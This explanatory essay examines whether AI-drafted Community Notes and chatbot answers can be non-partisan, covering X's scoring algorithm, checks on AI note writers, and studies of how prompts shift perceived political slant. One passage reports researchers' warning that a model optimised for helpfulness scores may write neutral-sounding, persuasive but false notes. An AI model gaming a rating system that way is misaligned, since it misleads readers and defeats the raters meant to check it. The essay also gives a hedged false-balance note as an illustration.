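# Fact-Check Notes Drafted by Language Models: Can They Be Non-Partisan, and What Do Prompt Constraints Do to Perceived Bias?

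## What a fact-check note is and what would make it non-partisan

A fact-check note is a short, sourced text that appears beneath a social media post and corrects it or adds context. The best-known system for producing them is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write the notes, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm publishes the notes supported by raters who usually disagree with each other. Since September 2025, automated accounts called AI note writers have also contributed. They draft notes with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and submit them for humans to rate.

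The people who build these systems want the notes to be non-partisan because a correction has little effect if half its readers dismiss it as propaganda. "Non-partisan" can mean at least four different properties, and a note can have one without another.

Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of the programme's public data, X at first admitted only a small group of users in the United States and kept their notes on a separate site. In November 2022 it renamed the programme and began placing highly rated notes directly under posts, and over the next two years it admitted users worldwide. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the public data held about 133 million ratings by 1.15 million people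 on 1.87 million notes. Other companies have copied the idea. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which the company uses instead of third-party fact-checkers.

On 1 July 2025, X announced that it would let automated writers contribute to Community Notes. It said their notes would show only "if found helpful by people from different perspectives", the same condition that human notes already faced (quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors all work on Community Notes, dates the first admission to 2 September 2025. R Street Institute found that AI accounts wrote 0.2% of notes that month and 12.7% in March 2026. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*,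 eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

### One post, four tests

In an invented example, Governor Hale, a Democrat, took office in January 2023. In the summer of 2026, a Republican commentator posts, "Unemployment has doubled since Hale took office." A contributor proposes a note that reads, "State labour figures put unemployment at 4.1% in January 2023 and 4.6% in June 2026," and links to the table. Whether the note is non-partisan depends on whether the question is about its wording, its accuracy, the choice of this post for correction, or how readers receive it.

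Whether a note is worded neutrally depends only on its text. The note above is neutral. A different note could use the same figures and source but read, "Another lie from Hale's enemies. Unemployment went from 4.1% to 4.6%." That version is just as accurate, but it accuses the commentator of lying and sides with the governor.

Judging a note's accuracy requires comparing it with the facts. Suppose the contributor misreads the table and writes that unemployment fell to 3.6%. The wording is still neutral, but the note is now false in a way that flatters Hale, and a reader who does not open the link cannot tell. Community Notes lets raters flag false information and biased wording separately, with tags that include "Incorrect information" and "Argumentative or biased language" (Li, De and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*).

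Omission makes accuracy harder to judge. If unemployment under Hale had risen to 8.3% in 2024 before falling again, the commentator's claim would have been true for a while, and a note that gave only the first and last figures would be misleading even though both were correct. Omission is also the fault that AI note writers most often allege in posts. When they submit a note, they must say what is wrong with the post, and in R Street Institute's data they ticked "missing important context" on 80.3% of their notes, compared with 59.5% for human writers.

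Whether posts were chosen even-handedly depends on the whole body of notes. Suppose the same contributor corrects fifty posts by Hale's opponents but leaves alone an ally's post that falsely credits the governor with the country's fastest job growth. Each of the fifty notes may be accurate and politely worded, but together they still help one party. Correcting each side equally often would not necessarily be fair either, because one side may have posted more false claims. To judge the choice, an observer needs some estimate of which posts deserved a note.

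The remaining property is acceptance by readers of all parties. This depends on the audience, so even a faultless note can fail to gain it. Republican readers may reject the plain note because they distrust labour figures from an agency that reports to Hale. Researchers often ask people about perceived slant, the political lean that readers say they see in a text, regardless of its accuracy. Perceived slant is close to acceptance but not the same, since a reader can detect a lean in a note and still find the note useful.

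A fact-check note can lose acceptance even when its accuracy hasn't changed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted an unsupported story that Jacqueline Kennedy had tried to get methamphetamine by passing it off as vitamin injections. The note earned a helpful rating in about three hours. The operator of a Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day it lost that rating.

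Each property needs its own evidence. A survey in which Democrats and Republicans both approve of the Hale note supports a claim about acceptance, and perhaps about wording. It doesn't show whether 4.6% is the right figure, and it doesn't address the ally's uncorrected post.

### How Community Notes scores a note

X built its algorithm to find acceptance across viewpoints. A rater marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the system stores the answer as 1, 0.5 or 0. The algorithm then fits a model that predicts every rating as a sum of four parts:

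predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean captures how generous raters are overall. The rater term captures how far one person's ratings run above or below that mean, so praise from someone who likes everything counts for less. The product at the end represents viewpoint. The algorithm infers each rater's factor from their past ratings, without any information about their politics, and people who regularly disagree about the same notes end up with factors of opposite sign. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these factors correlate closely with politics, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones. Each note also gets a factor. When the rater's and note's factors have the same sign, the product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.

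The remaining term, the note term, is the helpfulness score. It measures the part of a note's ratings that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains.

A small calculation shows the effect. Note A is the taunting note about Hale's enemies, and Note B is the plain one. Eight left-leaning raters, each with a factor of −1, and two right-leaning raters, each with a factor of +1, rate both notes. To keep the arithmetic short, the global mean and all rater terms are zero, and raters can give any value between 0 and 1. The left-leaning raters give Note A 1.0, the right-leaning raters give it 0.2, and everyone gives Note B 0.75.

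For Note A the model has to satisfy two equations:

- left-leaning raters: score − note factor = 1.0
- right-leaning raters: score + note factor = 0.2

Adding them shows that twice the score is 1.2, so the score is 0.6 and the note factor is −0.4. For Note B, both groups give 0.75, so the note factor is zero and the score is 0.75.

| | Note A (taunting) | Note B (plain) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight left-leaning raters | 1.0 | 0.75 |
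| Two right-leaning raters | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Raw mean of the ten ratings | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | −0.4 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score, no penalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Helpfulness score, with the penalty for few ratings | 0.32 | 0.395 |

Note A has the higher simple average, but Note B has the higher helpfulness score because, in this example, the score is the midpoint between the two groups' ratings, regardless of group size. Eighty more left-leaning raters who found Note A helpful would raise its simple average to almost 1 but leave its unpenalised score at 0.6.

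The last row of the table brings in a penalty that the simple version leaves out. When the algorithm fits the model, it adds a cost for every number that strays from zero. Li and Bakker describe the consequence: the cost on a note's score stays the same however many ratings the note has, while the evidence that pulls the score upward grows with each rating, so notes with few ratings come out too low. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, puts a figure on it. With the viewpoint part held fixed, the penalty works like about nine extra ratings of zero on every note:

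score = average leftover rating × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 8.97)

The "leftover" is what remains of a rating after the model has subtracted the mean, the rater term and the viewpoint product. With ten ratings the multiplier is about 0.53, which takes Note B from 0.75 to 0.395 and Note A from 0.6 to 0.32. (A full fit would adjust the note factors at the same time, so the exact figures would differ a little.)

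That leaves Note B just short of helpful status, which makes a note visible to everyone. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some further minimums. Note B would qualify with an eleventh rating like the others, while Note A would need eighteen ratings in total.

So the formula does not bar Note A outright, even though right-leaning raters plainly dislike it, because its factor of −0.4 is within the limit. But the example assumes a global mean of zero, which makes it too easy for Note A to qualify. Truong and colleagues report a global mean of 0.17 on the full data. With that subtracted and everything else unchanged, Note B needs 20 ratings and Note A needs 120. X has also added a separate check, which R Street Institute describes as a flag for notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint. A flagged note stays hidden even if most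 of its raters liked it.

The penalties also favour attributing support for a note to shared politics when it could instead reflect quality, because the penalty on a note's score has a weight of 0.15 and the penalty on the factors has a weight of only 0.03. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) also gives these figures. Laprevotte points out that an additional favourable rating from a person on the note's own side can even lower the note's score.

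A note can also be rated not helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* puts the cutoff at a score of −0.08 or below. X added a second route in February 2025, documented in Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025). A note is rejected this way when at least three raters of each factor sign have judged it, each side's average is 0.4 or less, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. This rule requires agreement across viewpoints to reject a note, just as the main score does to approve one. It could never reject Note A, which got perfect marks from the left.

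All other notes have the status "needs more ratings", and most notes keep it. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* counts 10.9% of proposed notes as visible. Some hidden notes divide raters, while others have hardly any ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings, which is in practice the minimum for public display. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every main condition except the score, and estimated that about a third would pass if they kept drawing ratings like the ones they already had. A note can therefore be hidden without anyone having objected to it. Notes that arrive late also have less time to collect ratings. Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. On the posts it shared with human writers, 66% of the human notes were there first, and the AI's notes collected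 fewer ratings. But AI note writers are not always late. Miller and colleagues report that X's own writer, the largest of them, submits the first lasting note on 60% of the posts it shares with any other writer.

X recalculates the scores every hour and freezes a note's status two weeks after the note is created. The model described here is the core of a larger system that includes variants for particular regions and topics. Since November 2025, a second kind of scorer has also been able to approve notes with fewer ratings.

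The helpfulness score measures one of the four properties, acceptance, and only among volunteers who chose to rate, a pool with its own weaknesses. Wording and accuracy affect the score only to the extent that raters notice and care about them. Even-handed choice does not affect it, because the formula does not compare the posts that contributors correct on one side with those they correct on the other. A contributor who wrote notes only against Hale's opponents could still have every note shown as helpful.

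Some evidence suggests that accepted notes tend to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues, whose work Miller and colleagues cite, examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. But they published in 2024, when people wrote all the notes. Li and colleagues, who favour AI writers, warn that a model trained to maximise helpfulness scores may become very good at writing notes that sound neutral, persuade both sides and are wrong. The calm note with the false 3.6% is one such note.

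### Instructions in the prompt and rules outside it

The operator of an AI note writer can try to secure these properties in two ways. A prompt constraint is an instruction in the text given to the model, for example to stay neutral, keep to a certain length or cite only certain kinds of source. A structural constraint is a rule enforced outside the prompt, such as a filter on drafts, a limit on submissions or a requirement of human approval.

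A model prompted not to comment on anyone's motives will probably leave out "Hale's enemies", but the phrase may return with a different post or a newer model. A filter that scans drafts for such phrases always stops the ones it recognises, but it misses whatever its designer did not foresee and cannot write a better note. Training is neither a prompt instruction nor a filter, since it changes what the model tends to write before it receives any prompt. X's own note writer relies on both training and filters.

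Miller and colleagues describe an entry test that every AI note writer on X must pass, whatever its prompt contains. The test covers the writer's fifty most recent notes. At least 95% of them must have links that load, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) must pass at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. Another classifier, ClaimOpinion, scores each note on whether it addresses the claims in the post without imparting opinion. At least 30% of the writer's notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that X has shown as helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

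X limits how many notes an admitted AI writer may submit each day. The limit depends on the number of the writer's notes shown as helpful, minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total. A writer at 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and a writer at 20% may submit 500, the maximum. X also controls which posts AI writers receive. It builds lists from users' requests for notes and from signs of doubt, such as replies that ask X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true, and it opens the longer lists only to writers with a good record. The interface for AI writers accepts only notes that call the post misleading, according to R Street Institute, whereas human writers may also argue that a post is not misleading.

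These rules cover the four properties unevenly. The harassment check and ClaimOpinion deal with wording. ClaimOpinion also reflects acceptance, because X trained it on raters' tags and on what happened to earlier notes, and the quota rewards acceptance directly. The lists tie the choice of posts to users' complaints, which may or may not be balanced between parties. The rules do the least to ensure accuracy. The link check tests whether a page loads, not whether it supports the note, so the false 3.6%, with a working link to the state's table, could pass the entire entry test. The operator's own checks or the raters would then have to catch it.

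The layers also make it harder to tell what a prompt achieves. By the time the public sees an AI-drafted note, the model has either followed its instructions or ignored them, the operator's filters have removed some drafts, and raters have kept most of the others from being shown. If readers of both parties then accept the note, that may be due to the instruction to stay neutral, the filters, or the raters. Separating these effects requires an experiment in which the same model writes about the same posts with and without the instruction, and people judge the notes before any are screened out.

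Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes beyond X to the whole internet, as "community notes for everything". A reader who met a doubtful claim on any website would see a small card with a correction or caveat, and the system would show only cards that a large consensus of readers would find helpful. Language models would write the cards, and classifiers would predict which ones readers of a given page would accept. A card could then go live early, and readers' actual reactions would later be used to check the predictions. This would loosen the strictest structural constraint on X, where people have to approve a note before the public sees it. Forethought roughly estimates the cost at one to ten cents for a text the length of a tweet, which is small for anything with thousands of readers. It expects the harder problems to be social, namely whether people would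 adopt the system and whether they would trust good versions of it and distrust distorted ones.

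## A neutrality instruction judged by 10,007 Americans

In May 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University published *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, which tests how telling a model to be neutral affects its political answers. The paper studies answers to questions, not fact-check notes. It is relevant to notes because members of the public judged the models' answers, with and without the instruction, before any filter or rating algorithm had removed the weaker drafts.

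### From paired answers to a slant score

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The researchers also asked respondents what else they would ask a model, and added some of the suggestions to the study. Topics included the death penalty, school vouchers, birthright citizenship, gun control and tariffs. The 10,007 respondents, all in the United States, made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each, without knowing which model had written which answer.

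In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer describes how respondents judged pairs of answers. For each pair, they said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of any bias. The researchers averaged these judgments into a slant score for each model, with negative scores indicating a lean towards the Democrats.

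In a simplified version of such an average, each judgment that an answer leans Democratic counts as −1, each that it leans Republican as +1, and each that it has no slant as 0. If 100 people judge a model's answers, and 27 see a Democratic lean, 10 a Republican lean and 63 none, the score is (−27 + 10) ÷ 100 = −0.17. The score would be the same if 17 people saw a Democratic lean and nobody saw a Republican one. Similarly, a score of zero could mean that nobody saw a lean or that equal numbers saw opposite ones.

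OpenAI's o3 model had an actual score of −0.17, and respondents saw a Democratic lean on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Respondents saw a Democratic lean on six topics, a Republican lean on three and no slant on 21, so its near-zero score came mostly from answers that looked neutral.

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, followed by the models of Elon Musk's company xAI. The averages for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were not statistically different from neutral, so Fox Business slightly overstates the result when it writes that all major models have a left-wing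 bias. Still, because Democrats also saw a left slant, the main finding is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion of technology companies.

Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports a later round covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Again, all of them except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning. xAI's Grok now had the strongest left slant. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models.

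### What changed when the models had to be neutral

For the experiment, the researchers added a simple request for neutrality to the models' instructions. This reduced the left slant that respondents saw, particularly among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Respondents also found the neutral answers better and more trustworthy. Republicans became only modestly more interested in using the models in future.

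When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it, because abolition "promotes fairness" and shows that life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both positions and concluded that "states remain divided on its use". Across the study, the neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides", which Grimmer calls "ambivalent-type terms".

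Google's answer covers considerations that Alibaba's leaves out, and it also hedges. The experiment varied the instruction, not the individual words, so it can't show which of these differences made readers prefer it. This matters to a note writer because adding a missing fact improves a note, while calling the subject complex does not.

The researchers also found that a model told to be neutral could write an answer that people found more neutral, but models could not assess bias as the respondents did. Hall adds that models' ratings of each other's political bias frequently diverge from those of real Americans. Asking a language model to check its own notes for bias is therefore a weak safeguard. X's ClaimOpinion classifier has a better basis for its judgments because it was trained on human raters' tags.

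### A more detailed instruction

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested a much more specific prompt on newer models. They took 200 questions on 20 controversial issues, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, and collected 208,152 ratings of the answers from 7,434 Americans. Five models gave their default answers. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote one answer for the policy in question, one against it and one balanced. Participants rated how much they approved of the answers, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They grouped participants by their position on each issue, not by party.

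To produce a balanced answer, GPT-5.4 first wrote the case for each side. A second prompt gave it both texts and asked for four paragraphs: an opening that acknowledged multiple perspectives, a short version of each case, and a closing on the trade-offs. The prompt required the two cases to be "the SAME length", limited the whole answer to 150 words, and ended its description of the closing with "Do not take a side." The researchers regenerated any answer that ran too long or gave one side more lines than the other. The result therefore reflects both a prompt constraint and a structural constraint.

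| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Argues the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| Argues the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

The balanced answer scored 0.08 higher than the default among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.03 lower among those on the liberal side. That fits the earlier experiment, where the neutrality instruction had the largest effect among Republicans.

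Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by two conditions. It must lie on the Pareto frontier, which means that no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among the answers that meet this condition, it must have the smallest gap between the sides. The balanced answer came out as the neutral one on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer managed more than 15%. Grok's default answers show why a small gap is not enough. The two sides approved of them almost equally, at 0.60 and 0.61, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer did better with one side and at least as well with the other. (Grok's near-equal approval does not show that xAI had corrected the slant Hall reported, because the questions and the measure were different.)

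The two research teams disagree about how much people want neutrality. In Hall's later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted, and Hall concludes that Americans on the whole prefer such answers. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, however, each side most approved of the answer that argued its own case, and its approval of the balanced answer was 0.06 lower. The designs may explain the difference. Hall sorted answers by the slant that people saw in them, and people who like an answer may call it unslanted for that reason. Stray and colleagues decided in advance which answers would be one-sided and assigned them at random, so their result is better evidence of how much approval drops when an answer is balanced.

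The researchers also asked participants whether each answer was fair. On average, people rated the one-sided answer that agreed with them as at least as fair as the balanced one, and the ratings differed by no more than 2%. When readers call a text fair, they may just mean that they agree with it.

Some participants objected to balance itself. Conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side, and Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. Participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the default ones, but they complained more often that the balanced answers presented a second side where none existed. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Vouchers are a policy question on which Americans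 do disagree, but the same complaint can be correct when the dispute is over a fact.

### When the claim is false

Both teams chose questions about values. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall wanted trade-offs that facts cannot settle, partly to rule out the possibility that their results came from readers mistaking unwelcome facts for bias. Stray and colleagues asked about support for a carbon tax, not about whether the climate is changing. This makes sense in a study of political slant, but it leaves out the central task of a fact-check note, which is to say that a claim is false or misleading.

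The post about Governor Hale makes such a claim: that unemployment has doubled, when it has gone from 4.1% to 4.6%. A model that has only a general instruction to be neutral, and that reacts to it as the models in the experiment did, might draft this note:

> Unemployment under Governor Hale is a complex issue with more than one side. Critics point to a rise since January 2023, while supporters say the labour market remains strong. Both views deserve careful consideration.

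The note is polite and contains nothing clearly untrue, but it doesn't tell readers whether unemployment has doubled. This is false balance, because the note presents a question that the evidence settles as if it were still open. It also favours the commentator by leaving the false claim uncorrected. If a model hedged like this across thousands of notes, it would help whichever party made more false claims. Harrison raises a related worry that neutral answers in general can reinforce the status quo. A neutral note under a false post could likewise reinforce the post's claim.

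A slant score could rank this hedged note above an accurate one. Suppose a panel is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 34% of the Republicans call the accurate note left-leaning while nobody else sees a lean in it. Under the simplified scoring, the accurate note gets −0.17, the same as o3. If nobody sees a lean in the hedged note, it gets zero. An operator choosing between two prompts on this score alone would pick the one that produced the hedged note.

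ClaimOpinion or X's raters might catch some of these drafts, but a better instruction would prevent more of them. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives Claude guidelines that separate the two kinds of question. They ask for factual accuracy on any topic, but for multiple perspectives only where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". They also ask for neutral terms in place of politically loaded ones where possible. Adapted to fact-check notes, the instruction could read:

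> Check the post's factual claim against the best available sources. If the evidence settles it, say in the first sentence whether the claim is right, then give the figures and the source. Do not soften the finding or add an opposing view for balance. If good sources disagree, explain how. Use neutral words, and do not comment on anyone's motives or party. If the post only expresses a value judgment, do not write a note.

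A model that followed this instruction could write, "Unemployment has not doubled. State labour figures put it at 4.1% in January 2023 and 4.6% in June 2026." The instruction to be neutral now applies to the wording, and the verdict depends on the evidence. The note is also short enough to fit under a post, unlike the four-paragraph format that worked for Stray and colleagues. Neither team tested an instruction like this one, so their results do not show how readers of different parties would respond to notes written under it.

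The model would still have to recognise which kind of claim it has been given. Hall cites a failure from February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person must decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but ordinary political posts are harder to classify. For example, "Hale has wrecked the job market" contains both a claim about employment and a judgment about what counts as wrecked. Stray and colleagues argue that most controversial questions mix facts and values in this way, and that people often disagree about which sources to believe.

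The tone of the post may matter too. Hall's team began with questions that did not lead the model towards an answer. Stray and colleagues included politically and emotionally charged questions, and approval of the answers to those was significantly lower. Posts that attract notes are often charged, so a neutrality instruction may achieve less on them than it did in the 2025 experiment.

Stray and colleagues hope that their standard would push models towards the truth anyway, because people on each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They leave this for future research, but the "hostile media effect", which they cite, is a reason to doubt it. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. If the commentator's followers dislike any correction of the Hale post, seeking their approval could lead a model to hedge.

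Hall is equally cautious about using perceived slant as a guide. In Harrison's account of the interview, Hall accepts that users may see an incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. Some matters of fact or principle, Hall says, "may need to outweigh perceptions of slant". The team planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and Hall thought people might perceive bias in a model that simply told them the facts. In that case, the instruction that prevents false balance would also make notes look more partisan to some readers.

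## How a 30-word limit changed a measure of political lean

The prompts in those experiments included explicit instructions to be neutral or balanced. An instruction about length or style, without any mention of politics, can also change how one-sided an answer looks. The best evidence comes from a chatbot test the Washington Post published in 2026 and an independent critic's rerun of it.

Washington Post reporter Kevin Schaul used political questions that researchers had designed to see how chatbots respond to divisive issues, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Post put them to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning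 arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3. It was 50% even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

The models received a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the question. It limited each answer to 30 words and called for writing at a 9th-grade level. It also barred them from mentioning the prompt, writing in the first person or giving "the essay" a title. It had no instruction to take a side or to avoid taking one.

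### Taking the prompt apart

The critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first with the Post's prompt, which gave similar results. The critic then removed the word limit but kept the other instructions, and after that removed the whole system prompt.

In the last step, the critic changed the set of questions. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and the Post had treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although conservatives are far from agreed on that. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

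| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's prompt | similar | 38.0% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without the system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same answers, minus the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The bottom row contains a subset of the answers in the row above, so the difference between the two rows has nothing to do with the prompt. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model in the earlier steps of the rerun (five to each of 30 questions) and 95 in the last (five to each of 19). If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers without a system prompt, 36 of them to the eleven questions that the critic dropped. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were also to those questions. GPT-5.5's fall from 34.0% to 15.8% therefore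 shows how much the score depends on which questions the tester asks.

The prompt's own effect is 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 (from about 80% to 34.0%) and 29 points for Claude (from 38.0% to 9.3%). Removing the word limit accounts for 21 of Claude's 29 points but only 18 of GPT-5.5's 46. For GPT-5.5, the four remaining instructions therefore mattered more than the word limit, at least when the limit was removed first. The split might have been different if the critic had removed those four first, because a model that is free to write at length may respond differently to an instruction about style.

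The critic also tested the prompt sentence by sentence. The word limit had the largest effect, which makes sense because a shorter answer has less room for a second argument. Surprisingly, "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter more than the 9th-grade reading level. The critic suspected the word "essay", because essays often argue for one side, and tried close paraphrases that left it out. The results were consistent with that suspicion. But the differences between the two sentences and between the paraphrases were both within the margin of error, so the "essay" explanation is a plausible guess. Even with 150 answers for each version of the prompt, a share near one half would be uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction, and by more if repeated answers to the same question tend to agree.

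Balance is possible in 30 words, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same limit and gave both sides almost every time. This is consistent with the critic's own hypothesis that the models have a mild centre-left inclination from training and that the prompt makes it harder for some of them to correct for it.

Researchers had encountered the same problem with an earlier generation of models. In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised a paper that had made a model choose between four degrees of agreement with political statements. According to Willison's summary, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, they found that models were far more likely to answer without bias when the question was open-ended. The critique itself, published by AI as Normal Technology under the same title, adds that outside researchers do not know what people ask chatbots, so they cannot tell which prompts would reveal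 bias that matters in practice.

### Answers that mention both sides and prefer one

The rerun does not rule out a left lean in GPT-5.5. The Post's categories record only whether an answer contains arguments from each side, and an answer can contain both while clearly favouring one. The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers under stricter rules. The rescored answers were those most favourable to the tested models, written without a system prompt in response to questions on which the parties actually disagree.

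GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side in 72.6% of its answers, although only 21.1% of its answers failed to treat right-leaning arguments substantively. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a leftward preference in 29.5% of its answers, all of which still gave right-leaning views serious consideration. A second measure rated each answer's overall lean, including its evidence, framing and final recommendation. On this measure, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, most of them moderately so, and 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 15.8% were centre-left and 81.1% took no side.

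Mentioning both sides is thus a weak test of neutrality. One commenter on the rerun imagined a model that always presents both arguments but, when asked to choose, always picks the left-wing policy. Few people would call that model neutral. Another commenter thought hot-button issues were the wrong place to look for bias, and that a better test would check whether a model follows evidence and reasoning equally well when they lead to a conclusion the left dislikes and when they lead to one the right dislikes. That test is more relevant to fact-check notes, which have to reach a verdict.

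The commenter with the imaginary model preferred the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on a map of economic and social views based on whether they agree with a list of statements. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots with quizzes of this kind. The commenter conceded that a middle score need not match the centre of any country's politics. The critic replied that a short agree-or-disagree statement brings out a model's first inclination, whereas users see what the model says after correcting for it. A middle score could also come from opposite answers that cancel out, as with the slant scores in the Westwood, Grimmer and Hall study.

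The labels "left" and "right" also complicate the test. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model could present them as reasonable only by treating facts or basic rights as open to debate. Gemini, the most balanced model in the test, was also the only one to offer an argument for conquering territory, which was that it could strengthen the American economy. The positions these labels cover also change over time. The critic points out that before Donald Trump, most Republicans cited the evidence that tariffs do harm, and a model that cites it today looks left-leaning. But these problems don't explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

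Even deciding whether an answer contains both sides left room for dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels. When the critic compared GPT-5.6 Sol's labels with Fable 5's, most of the disagreements were about answers written without the word limit. Fable 5 had sometimes counted an answer as presenting both sides when it discussed right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Longer answers are harder to classify, which matters because the rerun mainly compares short answers with long ones.

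### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built an automated test of political bias. In both, a language model reads the answers and scores them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions of each of 100 topics. The versions run from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the responses for five faults:

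- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively where several views are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal questions. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions.

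OpenAI concluded that bias in its models was infrequent and mild, but the 10,007 Americans had seen a clear Democratic lean in o3. The questions and scales differed, so both results can be right, but a low bias score from a model grader does not guarantee that readers will see no slant. Axios, which interviewed the researchers, also reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) that the public probably perceives more bias than the test measured.

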